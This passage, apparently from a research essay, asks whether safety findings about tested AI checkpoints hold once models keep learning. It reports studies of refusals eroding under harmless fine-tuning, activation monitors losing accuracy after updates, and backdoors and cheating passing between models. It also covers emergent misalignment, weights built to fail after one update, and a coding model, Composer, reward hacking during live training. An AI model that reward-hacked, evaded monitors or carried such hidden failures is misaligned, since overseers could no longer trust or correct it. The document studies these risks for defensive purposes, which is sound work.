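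Shah and colleagues give sensible reasons for expecting it to last. Companies have spent heavily on suitable chips, a large workforce has the right skills, and no rival approach shows similar promise. They acknowledge, however, that rising costs make a cheaper alternative more attractive. The assumption is probably right, but the definition is so broad that it could be right even if continual learning changed a model in ways no fine-tuning study had observed.

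The plan covers less than its definition of the paradigm includes. It addresses abilities that models acquire through gradient descent, so defenders can cite it in support of the first premise. But it leaves goal drift, the outcome that worries sceptics most, to future work. It also relies on an accurate signal of whether each of the AI's actions is good or bad. Shah and colleagues expect this signal to be expensive, and available only for actions that come up in training. A product that learns from its users replaces much of that careful supervision with their reactions.

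They say that if the assumption failed, many of their plans would no longer be appropriate and they would need to "fundamentally reconsider" their approach.

### Forgetting and the erosion of safety training

The second premise has the most experimental support. The one-weight example shows how catastrophic forgetting happens in a simple case. Safety researchers have found a similar pattern in refusals. When developers fine-tune a model on new material, it often becomes more willing to help with harmful requests. Earlier studies found that fine-tuning on ten examples could be enough to compromise a model's safety, and that even harmless data could weaken it.

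The two fields also use similar remedies. To prevent forgetting, developers can replay old examples along with new ones, penalize changes to weights important for old tasks, or store new learning in separate modules. To preserve safety, they can mix examples of refusal into the new data, remove the part of an update that conflicts with the safety objective, or confine changes to a small set of added weights.

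If a refusal is a learned behaviour like any other, decades of work on forgetting may also be useful for safety. But developers may want some of a model's preferences to change when laws or social norms do, whereas they never want it to get worse at arithmetic. *Beyond Static Models* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) observes that continual alignment must reweigh competing preferences instead of treating everything from the past as equally worth keeping. And forgetting can explain why a model loses a good habit, but not why it gains a new bad one, such as Composer's broken tool calls.

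Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, asked which training examples damage a model's safety alignment. For each example, they computed the size of the gradient, which measures how strongly training on that example would change the weights. They then fine-tuned two models on 3,000 examples from Dolly, a collection of about 15,000 harmless instructions and answers. One version of each model received the examples with the largest gradients, another examples near the median, and a third a random selection.

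Before this training, Qwen2.5-7B complied with 2.1% of a set of harmful requests. Afterwards it complied with 18.4% if trained on large-gradient examples, 12.7% if trained on random ones and 5.8% if trained on moderate-gradient ones. Llama-3.1-8B's rate rose from 3.2% to 15.1%, 9.8% and 4.9%, in the same order. All the training examples were harmless in content. Those with large gradients tended to require very short answers, such as a category or a single fact, while the models had learned to reply at length.

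The researchers suspect that large-gradient examples push a model back towards its state before safety training. Pretraining uses far more data than safety training, so what the model learned then may be more firmly established. Measurements of KL divergence, which is how much one probability distribution differs from another, fit this explanation. Models trained on large-gradient examples produced outputs closer to the pretrained model's, and further from the safety-trained model's, than models trained on moderate-gradient examples. The direct evidence from the gradients is weaker, because they pointed towards the pretrained weights only slightly more often, only in the last layer, and in different parts of that layer in the two models.

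In the main experiment, Bach and colleagues fine-tuned three models on four subjects in turn: general instructions, mathematics, medical questions and reading comprehension. They compared six ways of fine-tuning. The table gives the share of harmful requests that succeeded, averaged over the four stages.

| Training method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 36.7% | 44.2% | 16.6% |
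| Random selection of examples | 31.1% | 31.9% | 11.8% |
| Penalty for KL divergence from the safety-trained model | 33.5% | 43.6% | 17.8% |
| Penalty for changing weights important to old tasks | 17.4% | 40.2% | 14.1% |
| New learning kept in separate directions (O-LoRA) | 16.5% | 23.3% | 6.8% |
| Selection of moderate-gradient examples | 10.2% | 18.3% | 6.0% |

Selecting moderate examples worked best for every model, although results varied widely between training stages, and O-LoRA was close behind on Qwen3. The method added 51% to the computation. Capping the size of each gradient step helped much less, leaving the rate at 31.2% for Qwen2.5, so the problem depends on which examples a model learns from as well as how large its steps are.

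The table only partly supports the parallel between forgetting and safety erosion, because a classic remedy for forgetting didn't always protect refusals. Elastic weight consolidation, the penalty for changing important weights, halved Qwen2.5's harmful responses but barely helped Llama. On a second, more varied set of attacks, it left Llama slightly worse than ordinary fine-tuning did, at 31.0% against 27.8%.

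### Why some training forgets less

The kind of training also makes a large difference. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate supplied answers, with reinforcement learning, which rewards the model's own successful answers. They trained Qwen 2.5 3B on mathematics, chemistry questions and using software tools, and a 7-billion-parameter robot model to pick up a can. They then tested the models on unrelated abilities. Because each method can trade new learning against forgetting, they trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best trade-offs each method achieved.

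With reinforcement learning, the models learned the new task while their older abilities stayed almost unchanged. Supervised fine-tuning reached similar scores on the new task but caused substantial forgetting. In mathematics, even small gains from supervised fine-tuning came with a sharp loss of older abilities.

To find out why, Shenfeld and colleagues looked for a measurement that would predict forgetting whatever the training method. The best was the KL divergence between the original model, π₀, and the trained model, π, on questions from the new task:

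KL(π₀‖π) = Σ π₀(y|x) log[π₀(y|x) / π(y|x)]

The sum runs over possible answers y to a question x, and the researchers averaged the result over many questions. In a small image-recognition experiment, this quantity accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting, compared with 34% to 58% for measures of how far the weights had moved. In the language models, it accounted for 71%. Large changes in the weights sometimes caused no forgetting, and small changes sometimes caused it.

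The image experiment also shows why reinforcement learning tends to keep the divergence low. The model saw a handwritten digit and had to show whether it was even or odd by naming any digit of the same kind. Suppose that for a picture of a 4, a model initially answers "4" 60% of the time, "8" 20%, "2" 1% and "9" 19%. Reinforcement learning rewards the three even answers and discourages "9", so the model ends up at about 74% for "4", 25% for "8" and 1% for "2". Supervised training might instead teach the model to answer "2" every time. Both models would always be right, but the second would have dropped the answers it originally gave 99% of the time. In the direction that the researchers' proof uses, the KL divergence is about 0.2 for the first model and 4.6 for the second.

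Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, this kind of reinforcement learning arrives at the successful solution closest to where it started. The important factor is on-policy training, in which the model learns from its own answers. On-policy methods forgot less whether or not they also penalized wrong answers. Supervised training could even beat reinforcement learning when the researchers chose labels that kept the divergence as small as possible. Their proposed law therefore applies to the result of training, whichever method produced it.

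Bach and colleagues' divergence measurements are consistent with this, although their disappointing result with a KL penalty might seem to contradict it. The moderate examples that best preserved safety also kept each model closest to its safety-trained outputs, with a divergence of 0.17 against 0.25 for large-gradient examples in Qwen2.5, and 0.06 against 0.14 in Llama. The penalty may have been too weak to keep the models close to those outputs. The two studies also measured different things, since Shenfeld and colleagues tested general abilities and truthfulness but not refusals.

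The finding is encouraging for Composer. Cursor keeps its training data entirely or almost entirely on-policy, so each round should disturb the model's older abilities relatively little. But a small change can still be bad. If sending a broken tool call is the way to earn a reward that requires the least change to the model, training that favours small changes may teach the model to send broken calls.

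### Where conditions stop being similar

Bach and colleagues' results show that safety can depend heavily on the training data, even when every example is harmless. A developer can leave out the most damaging examples in a laboratory, but in use, a company might ask its assistant for one-word answers thousands of times a day, producing the kind of short-answer data that weakened refusals most. A developer could filter that data too, but would discard some of what the system most needs to learn. Training on the examples with the smallest gradients preserved safety even better, but lowered average task scores by 0.8 to 1.9 points.

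Titans is designed to do the opposite of such filtering, treating a large gradient as a sign that something is worth remembering. The damage that Bach and colleagues found may not occur in Titans, because its gradients concern recall and change a separate memory rather than the weights that hold the model's refusals. But their experiments cannot show that Titans is safe.

We can also learn little from four rounds of fine-tuning about a system that trains for years, because neural networks can gradually lose their ability to learn, a problem called loss of plasticity. *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare et al., 2024) trained networks on long series of image-recognition and reinforcement-learning tasks. With standard methods, the networks eventually learned new tasks no better than a shallow network would. Randomly resetting a small share of the least-used units prevented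 the decline, and the paper concluded that gradient descent alone is not enough for sustained learning.

Their networks were much smaller than today's language models and were not pretrained on most of the internet, so the problem may be milder in commercial systems. If it does appear there, it weakens two of the premises. The same update rule would have different effects early and late in a system's life, and a system that kept learning well might need changes that do not come from gradients. The loss of learning ability could also make safety problems harder to fix, since a model that learns poorly would respond poorly to corrective training too.

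The most serious difficulty arises when a system learns how to learn. In ordinary fine-tuning, people choose the loss and the learning rate. In Hope, the parts of the model that set the learning rate, decide how much to retain and produce the targets for learning all change as the model processes text. Hope still takes a gradient step on a squared error, which satisfies the first premise. But the same text could affect two copies of the model differently if earlier text had changed their learning procedures in different ways.

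*VisionHOPE* (2026), which adapts Hope to image models, describes this as stored content and the learning rule evolving together. The updates were unstable without constraints, so the adaptation had to limit the size of each step. This instability concerns whether image models can be trained at all and isn't evidence about a language model's values, but it does show that familiar results from gradient descent may need rechecking when the learning procedure also changes. Defenders of the argument can reply that ordinary training sets the starting state of all these parts, so researchers can study a learned update rule before release. The researchers would then have to find out how the rule changes over long use.

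### Which findings about training survive

The finding most likely to carry over is that learning something harmless can weaken safety. This requires that new learning change the weights that hold a model's refusals and that its objective not reward keeping those refusals. Both can easily be true of a product that retrains its whole model on customer feedback. Bach and colleagues found the effect in three models, and the advantage of selecting moderate examples held when they changed the order of the subjects. On the more varied attacks, selecting these examples cut Llama's rate of harmful responses from 27.8% to 5.0%. There is less reason to expect this damage from a memory that remains separate and disappears after each session, as in Titans.

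Composer learned to exploit its reward while training on real users, and Cursor also reports unexpected reward hacking from the artificial tasks it used to train a later version, Composer 2.5. In one type of task, Cursor removes a feature from a working program, asks the model to rebuild it, and scores the result with automatic tests. Real and artificial tasks offer different shortcuts, but training on either can reward one that the developers did not intend.

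The link between KL divergence and forgetting also has a good chance of carrying over, since it held across several training methods. It would be practical for a live product too, because a developer could estimate forgetting using only the old model, the new model and questions from the latest task, without testing every ability the model had before. Shenfeld and colleagues caution that they do not know why the link exists or whether it holds for the largest models. They also did not study online reinforcement learning on data from a different policy, which could matter if a company trains on conversations that an earlier version of its model produced.

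Exact rates are much less likely to carry over. After two models were taught the same four subjects in the same way, one complied with 16.6% of harmful requests and the other with 44.2%. A company that plans to retrain its model on customer feedback can expect the model to refuse harmful requests less often, but it will have to test its own model to find out how much less often.

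## The argument that a learning system starts from a studied model

When a company turns a tested assistant into a learning system, the system starts as the checkpoint that researchers studied, and its first update changes the weights only slightly. Defenders of fixed-model research infer that knowledge of the checkpoint remains a good guide to the system, at least for a while. This inference holds only if the learner starts as a tested checkpoint, its early updates are small, and a model with nearly the same weights as the tested one behaves much like it.

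Companies largely control the first condition. Pretraining costs so much that they are unlikely to discard the result, and Cursor starts each round of Composer's live training from a version that has passed its tests. The condition would fail if a company tested its model with learning switched off and then turned it on for release, since nobody would have examined the parts that do the learning.

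Whether the second condition holds depends on the kind of training. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) compared the internal activity of several public models before and after further training, using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two patterns point in the same direction. After reinforcement learning, the similarity was at least 0.9998. After supervised fine-tuning on 800,000 samples prepared with a stronger model, it was between 0.79 and 0.96. Composer learns through short rounds of reinforcement learning, so its early updates are probably small. Small updates can add up over months, but this condition concerns only the early ones.

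The third condition is the hardest to establish, partly because "close" can mean several things.

### Closeness in weights, outputs and representations

Researchers can subtract one model's weights from the other's and measure the size of the difference. They can also compare the models' outputs, usually by KL divergence, or their internal representations, meaning the patterns of activity that the same text produces in each model.

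These measures can disagree. If two units inside a network swap places along with their connections, many of the weights change but the network computes exactly what it did before. A small change in the weights can also do a lot of damage if it is in the wrong direction. *AsFT* (2025) found that the weights of Llama-2-7B could move a long way along the line between the model's unaligned and aligned versions before safety suffered, but that safety declined rapidly in the directions produced by fine-tuning on harmful data. The paper calls the safe region a "narrow safety basin", and a developer who knows only how far the weights have moved cannot tell whether a model is still inside it.

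Outputs are a better guide to forgetting, as Shenfeld and colleagues found, but how much better is unsettled. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found a correlation of only 0.52 between output divergence and forgetting across its own models and tasks. That accounts for about 27% of the variation in forgetting, compared with the 71% Shenfeld and colleagues reported, and a larger divergence did not always go with more forgetting.

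### What a small KL divergence guarantees

Closeness in outputs does come with a mathematical guarantee. Let P be the tested model's probabilities over possible answers and Q the updated model's. The total variation distance between them is the largest gap between the probabilities they give to any set of answers S:

TV(P, Q) = max over S of |P(S) − Q(S)|

The set can be all refusals, all lies or all answers in German. A standard result called Pinsker's inequality limits this distance:

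TV(P, Q) ≤ √(KL/2)

If the KL divergence is 0.02, the right-hand side is √0.01, or 0.1, so no behaviour's frequency can change by more than 10 percentage points. A model that refused 95% of harmful requests will still refuse at least 85% of them. But a failure that testers saw in 0.1% of cases could, under this bound, rise to 10.1%. In a product that handles a million requests a day, failures could increase from 1,000 a day to 101,000.

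The bound is loose for rare events. Calculating the divergence for the failure alone gives a tighter limit. This limit depends on the order of the two models, because KL(P‖Q) and KL(Q‖P) usually differ. If KL(P‖Q) is 0.02, a failure rate of 0.1% can rise to about 2.4%. If KL(Q‖P) is 0.02, it can rise to about 1.2%, which is still 12 times the rate the testers reported.

Real divergences are often larger than 0.02, and they add up over the length of an answer. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (Shire and Kim, 2026) uses as a yardstick the divergence between copies of one Mistral model fine-tuned on the same harmless instructions with different random seeds, which was 0.086 per token. Over a 100-token answer, the divergence would be about 8.6, and the bound would then allow any change at all.

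The guarantee also holds only on average, and only over the prompts on which someone measured the divergence. An average of 0.02 is consistent with no change on 99% of prompts and a divergence of 2 on the remaining 1%, where the model could behave completely differently. A company that measures divergence on ordinary customer questions therefore learns little about how the system would respond to a request for help with a weapon. Defenders of the argument need experiments to show that nearby models behave alike.

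### Fine-tuned models stay connected to their starting point

One line of evidence comes from mixing two models' weights. A mixture of models A and B has the weights

θ(λ) = (1 − λ)θ(A) + λθ(B)

where λ runs from 0 to 1. Researchers measure the loss at points along this line. *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) defines the loss barrier as the highest loss on the line minus the average loss of the two ends. If the barrier is close to zero, the models are linearly connected.

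Averaging the weights of two separately trained networks usually does not produce a working network. *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026) explains that linear connection typically requires either a shared early stretch of training or rearranging one network's weights to match the other's. Fine-tuned versions of one pretrained model easily meet the first requirement because, as *Task Vector Descent* (2026) points out, they share a very long training history and differ only in the last adaptation.

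*Functional Equivalence in Attention* (2026) tested how much of that inheritance the connection needs by replacing parts of a pretrained transformer with random weights and then fine-tuning it. Models generally remained connected even after losing all their pretrained attention layers, which relate words to one another. When the whole network started from random weights, connection appeared only on small datasets, and not on ImageNet, a large image collection, or on three large text collections, despite an extensive search for ways to align the models. Connection therefore depends heavily on inherited weights, and a learning system inherits all of them.

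Connectivity may also indicate similar inner workings. *Permutation-Based Pre-trained Model Merging via Reciprocal Orthogonality* (2026) cites earlier research that linked connectivity to whether two models ignore the same changes in their input. But the loss in these experiments measures average performance on a task. Two models and every mixture of them can predict text equally well even if only one of the two refuses harmful requests. *Task Vector Descent* warns that a shared history does not guarantee that developers can merge any two fine-tuned models safely.

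### Probes and features after fine-tuning

Researchers can test more directly whether knowledge about a checkpoint survives by fitting a probe to the old model and applying it, unchanged, to the new one. They usually report the AUC, the chance that the probe gives a randomly chosen harmful prompt a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. The AUC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect probe.

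Tsatsos's results support the defenders. Tsatsos fitted probes for harmful requests to four base models and applied them to two successors of each, a chat model and a reasoning model trained on a stronger model's output. The direction that separates unsafe from safe prompts had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees, but the probes' AUC, initially 0.88 to 0.93, changed by at most 0.03 on the main test. A probe detects movement only along its own direction, so much of the rotation may not affect it. Directions unrelated to safety, such as the one for prompt length, rotated by similar amounts or more, so the rotation seems to be an ordinary effect of this kind of training.

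The probes made many errors to begin with. On a second set of prompts, they flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless requests that sounded harmful.

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) fitted probes at several stages in the training of the OLMo models. Between the base model and the later stages, the cosine similarity of the probe's direction was 0.72 in the smaller model and 0.83 in the larger. Among three stages of post-training, it was at least 0.998. A commercial system that keeps learning starts after post-training, and in the OLMo models this representation, at least, had largely settled by then.

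Duan (2026), however, found in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* that fine-tuning often makes probes less accurate. Duan fitted four kinds of probe at six depths in two chat models, then updated the models in various ways. Storing the weights at lower precision reduced AUC by 0.05 or more in only 1% to 3% of cases, but fine-tuning did so in 43% to 54%. In almost 14% of cases, fine-tuning left AUC below 0.70, which Duan counts as unusable. Large drops were most common for probes for private information (57% of all cases) and least common for probes that separate requests a model should refuse from harmless lookalikes (8%).

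The two sets of results are compatible because Tsatsos chose the best layer for each probe, whereas Duan counted all six depths and found that the failures clustered in particular tasks and layers. New probes fitted to Duan's updated models recovered most of the lost accuracy, so the information was still in the models but no longer lay along the directions the old probes used.

A probe can fail in practice even when its AUC is stable, because using it requires a threshold above which it raises an alarm. Shire and Kim set the threshold so that about 1% of harmless prompts would raise an alarm. When the chat version of Mistral-7B replaced the base version, false alarms rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, although AUC fell only from 0.917 to 0.911. After another Mistral update, false alarms almost disappeared, but the share of harmful prompts that the probe caught fell from 74% to 37%, again with hardly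 any change in AUC.

The best comparison with a learning system in their data comes from four updates that continued the post-training of a model that had already been fine-tuned. After these updates, the false-alarm rate was between 0.78 and 1.06 times its previous value. So a probe fitted to a finished assistant may well keep working through the first updates, though the evidence comes from only two model families.

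Learned features show a similar pattern. A sparse autoencoder breaks a model's internal activity into a dictionary of features, many of which people can interpret. In an experiment Tsatsos describes, a dictionary built from the base version of Mistral-7B preserved 98.85% of the chat version's predictive performance, against 99.01% for one built from the chat version itself. The same transfer worked poorly for a small Gemma model. Across three other pairs of model families, old dictionaries reconstructed new activity 7% to 8% less accurately, and familiar features activated in different patterns. *SAE as a Crystal Ball* (2026) found that fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics mainly affected a small subset of features.

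*Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) gives a clear counterexample outside language models. Standard fine-tuning of CLIP, which matches images with text, made the original dictionary useless and erased about 80% of its concepts. Averaging the old and new weights partly reversed the shift.

### Subliminal learning and shared origins

Models with a common origin also tend to react alike to the same training data. Some evidence for this comes from subliminal learning. Experimenters give a "teacher" model a trait, such as a love of cats, and have it write sequences of numbers. They discard anything that isn't a number and fine-tune a "student" model on the rest. When they ask the student for its favourite animal, it sometimes answers "cat".

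In the original experiments by Cloud and colleagues, the student picked up the teacher's bias from its numbers only if both models had started from the same weights. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that the student cannot recover the bias from the numbers unless it shares the internal structures that turn the teacher's bias into slightly unusual numbers. If this is right, models that start from the same weights store their traits in much the same way, which would help explain why knowledge of one applies to another.

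Later tests show that shared starting weights are not strictly necessary. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) varied what teacher and student had in common, using small models from the Pythia and OLMo families. The table shows how often a student preferred the teacher's animal more than every comparison student did, and the median rise in those runs, in percentage points. "Pretraining data" means the order of the data for Pythia and the collection of text for OLMo.

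| What teacher and student share | Pythia: runs | Pythia: rise | OLMo: runs | OLMo: rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The whole pretrained model | 97% | 35.3 | 86% | 9.6 |
| Starting weights only | 47% | 6.0 | 37% | 2.1 |
| Pretraining data only | 16% | 1.9 | 48% | 3.4 |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 | 37% | 2.5 |

Starting from the same random weights strengthened the effect in Pythia but not in OLMo. *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (2026) likewise found that the strict rule holds in a toy model but fails in larger models. In both Pythia and OLMo, though, the effect was much stronger when teacher and student were the same pretrained model, which is the relationship a learning system has to its own checkpoint.

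Researchers still disagree about how robust the effect is. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) attributes it to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by training only a small set of added weights. With a moderate number of added weights, a Qwen student mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers, compared with 9% before training. With many more added weights, it mentioned them in 10%, and the effect disappeared with ordinary fine-tuning of the whole model. But Tang and colleagues observed transfer with full fine-tuning in a Pythia model with 160 million parameters.

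The same similarity creates a risk for learning systems. *Beyond Owls* (2026) found that models can pass on more than tastes in this way, including a backdoor (a hidden behaviour triggered by a particular input) and a tendency to cheat in agent tasks. The results depended heavily on the exact setup. Still, a system that trains on text written by other copies of itself could acquire a bad trait that no reader would find in the text.

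### Emergent misalignment

Narrow fine-tuning can have broad effects, so small changes in training don't always produce small changes in behaviour. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to write code with security flaws without telling the user about them. The model then sometimes answered unrelated questions by saying that AI should enslave humanity. The researchers called this emergent misalignment. When they presented the same code as material for a security course, most of the effect disappeared, so the flawed code alone cannot explain it.

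Unlike a model that has merely lost its refusals, an emergently misaligned model volunteers harmful ideas when nobody has asked for them.

The size of the effect depends a lot on the test. The best-known rate, about 20% misaligned answers, comes from eight questions that the discoverers picked because they produced interesting behaviour. On 48 questions chosen in advance, the rate was 6%. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reproduced the effect in GPT-4o and then tested 12 open models. Only the two largest chat models in the set, with 235 billion and 671 billion parameters, became misaligned consistently. Models that were better aligned at the start tended to have larger drops in alignment.

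In the study, the models learned to write insecure code before they became broadly misaligned. In five of the seven training runs that produced misalignment, stopping early would have avoided it while keeping at least 90% of the new skill. A developer who fine-tunes a model once can stop at that point, but a system that keeps learning while in use has no planned end to its training.

A test on Llama-3.3-70B shows that a fine-tuned model can stay close to the original in some ways but not others. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) fine-tuned the model on risky financial advice, and misaligned answers to the test questions rose from 0% to 40.7%. By the bound above, so large a rise requires a KL divergence of at least 0.33 on those questions. The bound still holds, but a developer would have had to measure the divergence on questions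 far from the subject of the training. The model's internal representations had changed less than its behaviour. When researchers took a direction associated with honesty from the original model and strengthened it in the misaligned one, honesty on a standard test rose from 46% to 79%, above the original model's 56%, but misaligned answers fell only to between 21% and 24%.

So studying a checkpoint can help explain how its successor works even when it is a poor guide to what the successor does. It may also help to predict failures. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) identified a pattern of activity, already present before fine-tuning, that mediates the broad misalignment. Suppressing this pattern throughout fine-tuning reduced the share of misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while adding it to the original model raised the share to as much as 45.4%.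 In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) used a model's activity before fine-tuning to predict how well aligned its answers to different questions would be afterwards. But researchers still disagree about the cause of the misalignment. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) lists three rival explanations: a hidden persona, the intent that the data imply, and properties of the training process.

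A learning product might encounter the kind of data that causes this, although few companies would knowingly train on bad medical advice or insecure code. Schreiber and Goldstein cite research in which training on reward hacking had the same effect without any harmful content, and Composer learned to exploit its reward more than once. Harmless data may also contribute. *Position* (2026) reports that a model fine-tuned on aesthetic preferences gave misaligned answers 5.88% of the time, compared with 4.01% in an earlier experiment with deliberately misaligned code. It warns that a general loss of ability or weakened safety training could account for such a figure, so the result is better read as a baseline than as proof of a new persona.

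A company could miss the change if it tracked only an overall score. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) compared models fine-tuned on harmful advice with models fine-tuned on correct advice. The harmful advice made a model clearly more self-interested and more willing to help with harmful requests, but this would not have shown in a score averaged across all the questions.

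### Identical answers before an update

The defenders' argument has another weakness, because two models that behave identically today can respond differently to the same training. For example, a model might multiply its input by two weights, f(x) = abx. In one version, both weights are 1. In another, a is 10 and b is 0.1. Both versions return their input unchanged, so no test of their answers can distinguish them.

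Both versions then take one training step on an example with an input of 1 and a target of 2. The loss is half the squared error and the learning rate is 0.1. In the first version, each weight rises to 1.1, and the output becomes 1.21. In the second, a rises to 10.01 and b to 1.1, so the output becomes 11.01. The weights determine how a model will change as well as what it does now, but tests of its answers reveal only its current behavior.

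Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026), in *Hair-Trigger Alignment*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, turned this observation into a theorem. They begin with a set O of forbidden pairs, each made up of a question and an answer that the model must not give. A model is aligned in their sense if it never produces a forbidden pair. It is also robust to a batch of training data V if it remains aligned after one step of gradient descent on V, whatever the size of the step:

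θ⁺ = θ − α∇L(θ; V), for every α ≥ 0

According to the theorem, being aligned now does not imply being robust, for any non-empty O and V. The theorem also shows that no black-box evaluation, meaning one that uses only inputs and outputs, can certify that a model is robust, even with unlimited questions and even if everything in V is harmless.

The proof treats the end of the network as two linear layers, W₂W₁, and inserts an invertible matrix A between them:

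(W₂A)(A⁻¹W₁) = W₂W₁

The two versions answer every question identically, but their gradients differ. Bakman and colleagues show that, with a suitable A, a single gradient step can make the model give a chosen forbidden answer to a chosen question.

The proof assumes a squared-error loss, though the paper argues that the result extends to many others. It also assumes that only the two final layers change during the update and that the hidden layer between them has at least two units. The model must make some error on the batch, since otherwise there would be nothing to learn. The internal representation of the forbidden question must overlap with the batch's error-weighted representations, but the two must not line up exactly after passing through W₁. Real data would normally satisfy these last conditions.

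A second theorem shows that, under similar conditions, the number of forbidden answers that one update can release grows in proportion to the width of the hidden layer. Larger models can therefore have more failures that no question would reveal before the update.

### Whether ordinary models behave this way

Both theorems show that such models exist, but not that ordinary training produces them. A also has to suit the particular update. In the two-weight example, someone had to choose the lopsided version.

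Bakman and colleagues compared ordinary models with versions they had built to fail after an update. Each model received one update on 32 harmless examples. The ordinary Llama-3.2-3B gave safe answers to 97.5% of the harmful requests in a standard test before the update and 97.3% after it. The version built to fail dropped from 95.4% to 8.5%, and its honesty and protection of private information also fell sharply. When the update instead used school mathematics problems, which were unlike the data used to build that version, it still gave safe answers to 92.3% of the requests.

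The ordinary Mistral-7B was slightly less steady. Its score fell from 85.2% to between 78.6% and 85.1%, depending on the data. This loss from one harmless step was measurable, but much smaller than the collapse of the built models.

Bakman and colleagues leave open whether hair-trigger failures ever arise naturally and suggest that milder forms may appear after several harmless updates. The erosion of refusals that Bach and colleagues measured in Qwen and Llama fits that description, because it took thousands of examples and left most refusals in place.

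The danger is greater for a company that builds its learning system on a downloaded model, because whoever supplied the weights could have designed them to fail. Bakman and colleagues report that the failure in the models they built persisted over hundreds of update steps, so further harmless training would not necessarily remove it. A company that trained its own model has more reason to trust it because it knows how the weights were produced. Either company can copy its model, update the copy on the kind of data it expects from customers, and test it again. This would expose a failure that a small update on such data triggers, which no amount of questioning the original checkpoint could reveal.

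## How small changes add up, and what experiments have measured

A test on a copy of the model can show what one small update does, but a learning system may go through thousands. The sceptics' main reply to the defenders is that small changes compound, so a system that stays close to its checkpoint for a week could be far from it after a year. Whether this happens depends on how a system's existing drift affects its next change.

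### Four kinds of drift

Let x(t) be how far a system has moved from the tested checkpoint in one respect, such as honesty, after t updates. A value of 1 means it has moved far enough to make the original test results useless. A simple model of drift is:

x(t+1) = a·x(t) + b + noise

Here a sets how much of the existing drift carries over into the next step, and b is a push in the same direction at every step. The noise averages zero, and its standard deviation, σ, is the typical size of a random change in one step.

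With a = 1, b = 0 and σ = 0.01, the system drifts at random. Many of the changes cancel out, so the typical drift grows only with the square root of the number of steps. After 10,000 steps it is 0.01 × √10,000, or 1, compared with 100 if every change had been in the same direction.

With a = 1 and b = 0.001, the average drift reaches 1 after only 1,000 steps. Each push is a tenth the size of the random changes in the previous example, but the pushes never cancel out.

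With a = 0.99 and b = 0.001, each step removes 1% of the existing drift and adds 0.001. At a drift of 0.1 the two amounts are equal, so the system settles near that level. In general it settles near b/(1 − a), which can still be too much drift. If b were 0.01, the system would settle near 1.

With a = 1.01, a deviation grows by 1% at every step, which makes it about 21,000 times larger after 1,000 steps. A deviation of 0.001, too small for most tests to detect, would exceed 1 after about 700 steps.

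Strictly speaking, drift compounds only when a is above 1. When a is exactly 1, the total drift is the sum of the separate changes. The difference is easy to miss at first. The table shows this for three systems that start with no drift and receive the same push of 0.001 at each step, without noise.

| Value of a | Drift after 20 steps | After 100 steps | After 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.018 | 0.063 | 0.10 |
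| 1 | 0.020 | 0.10 | 1.0 |
| 1.01 | 0.022 | 0.17 | about 2,100 |

After 20 steps, the highest and lowest values differ by only 0.004. Noise with a σ of 0.01 would typically move each system by about 0.045 over those steps, so a short test could not distinguish the systems. The last figure in the table isn't realistic, because no habit can appear in more than 100% of a system's answers. A value of a above 1 can therefore describe a deviation's growth only while the deviation is small.

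How long 1,000 steps take depends on the product. Cursor's Composer, which goes through a round of training every five hours, would take about seven months. Chan imagines every large company having its own model that learns about the business and updates every minute. Such a model would make 1,000 updates in under 17 hours.

### What determines a, b and σ

The noise comes from chance, such as which users write in that day and which of their conversations end up in the same training batch. Larger batches average out more of this variation, which makes σ smaller.

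The push, b, comes from a lasting flaw in the data or the reward. For example, a flaw in Composer's reward pushed it in every round toward asking clarifying questions to avoid risky edits, until Cursor changed the reward. Correcting the reward stops the push, but when a is 1, the existing drift remains.

The value of *a* depends on whether anything responds to existing drift. A penalty for moving away from the checkpoint, user complaints, replayed examples of refusal and perhaps repeated character training can each bring *a* below 1. A release test that compares each version only with the previous one does not. Suppose the test can detect a fall in honesty of at least one percentage point, and each round lowers honesty by 0.1 points. Every version will pass, and after 100 rounds the system will be ten points less honest. A comparison with the original checkpoint would reveal the decline after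 ten rounds.

A real system also drifts in many respects at once, and each can have its own value of a. The system might keep refusing requests at close to its original rate while flattering users more and more.

### How a system's actions change its training data

For a to exceed 1, existing drift has to cause more drift in the same direction. This can happen when a system's behaviour influences the data it learns from, which Chan calls auto-induced distribution shift. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, give the example of a bank that predicts a loan applicant may default and so charges a high interest rate. The higher payments make default more likely, so when the bank retrains its model on the outcome, the data seem to confirm the prediction.

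Suppose an assistant starts to flatter its users a little more. If the users who dislike flattery leave, those who remain will reward flattery more, and the next round of training will push harder toward it. But if the annoyed users stay and complain, training will reduce the flattery. The same assistant could therefore have a value of *a* above or below 1, depending on whether those users leave or stay and complain.

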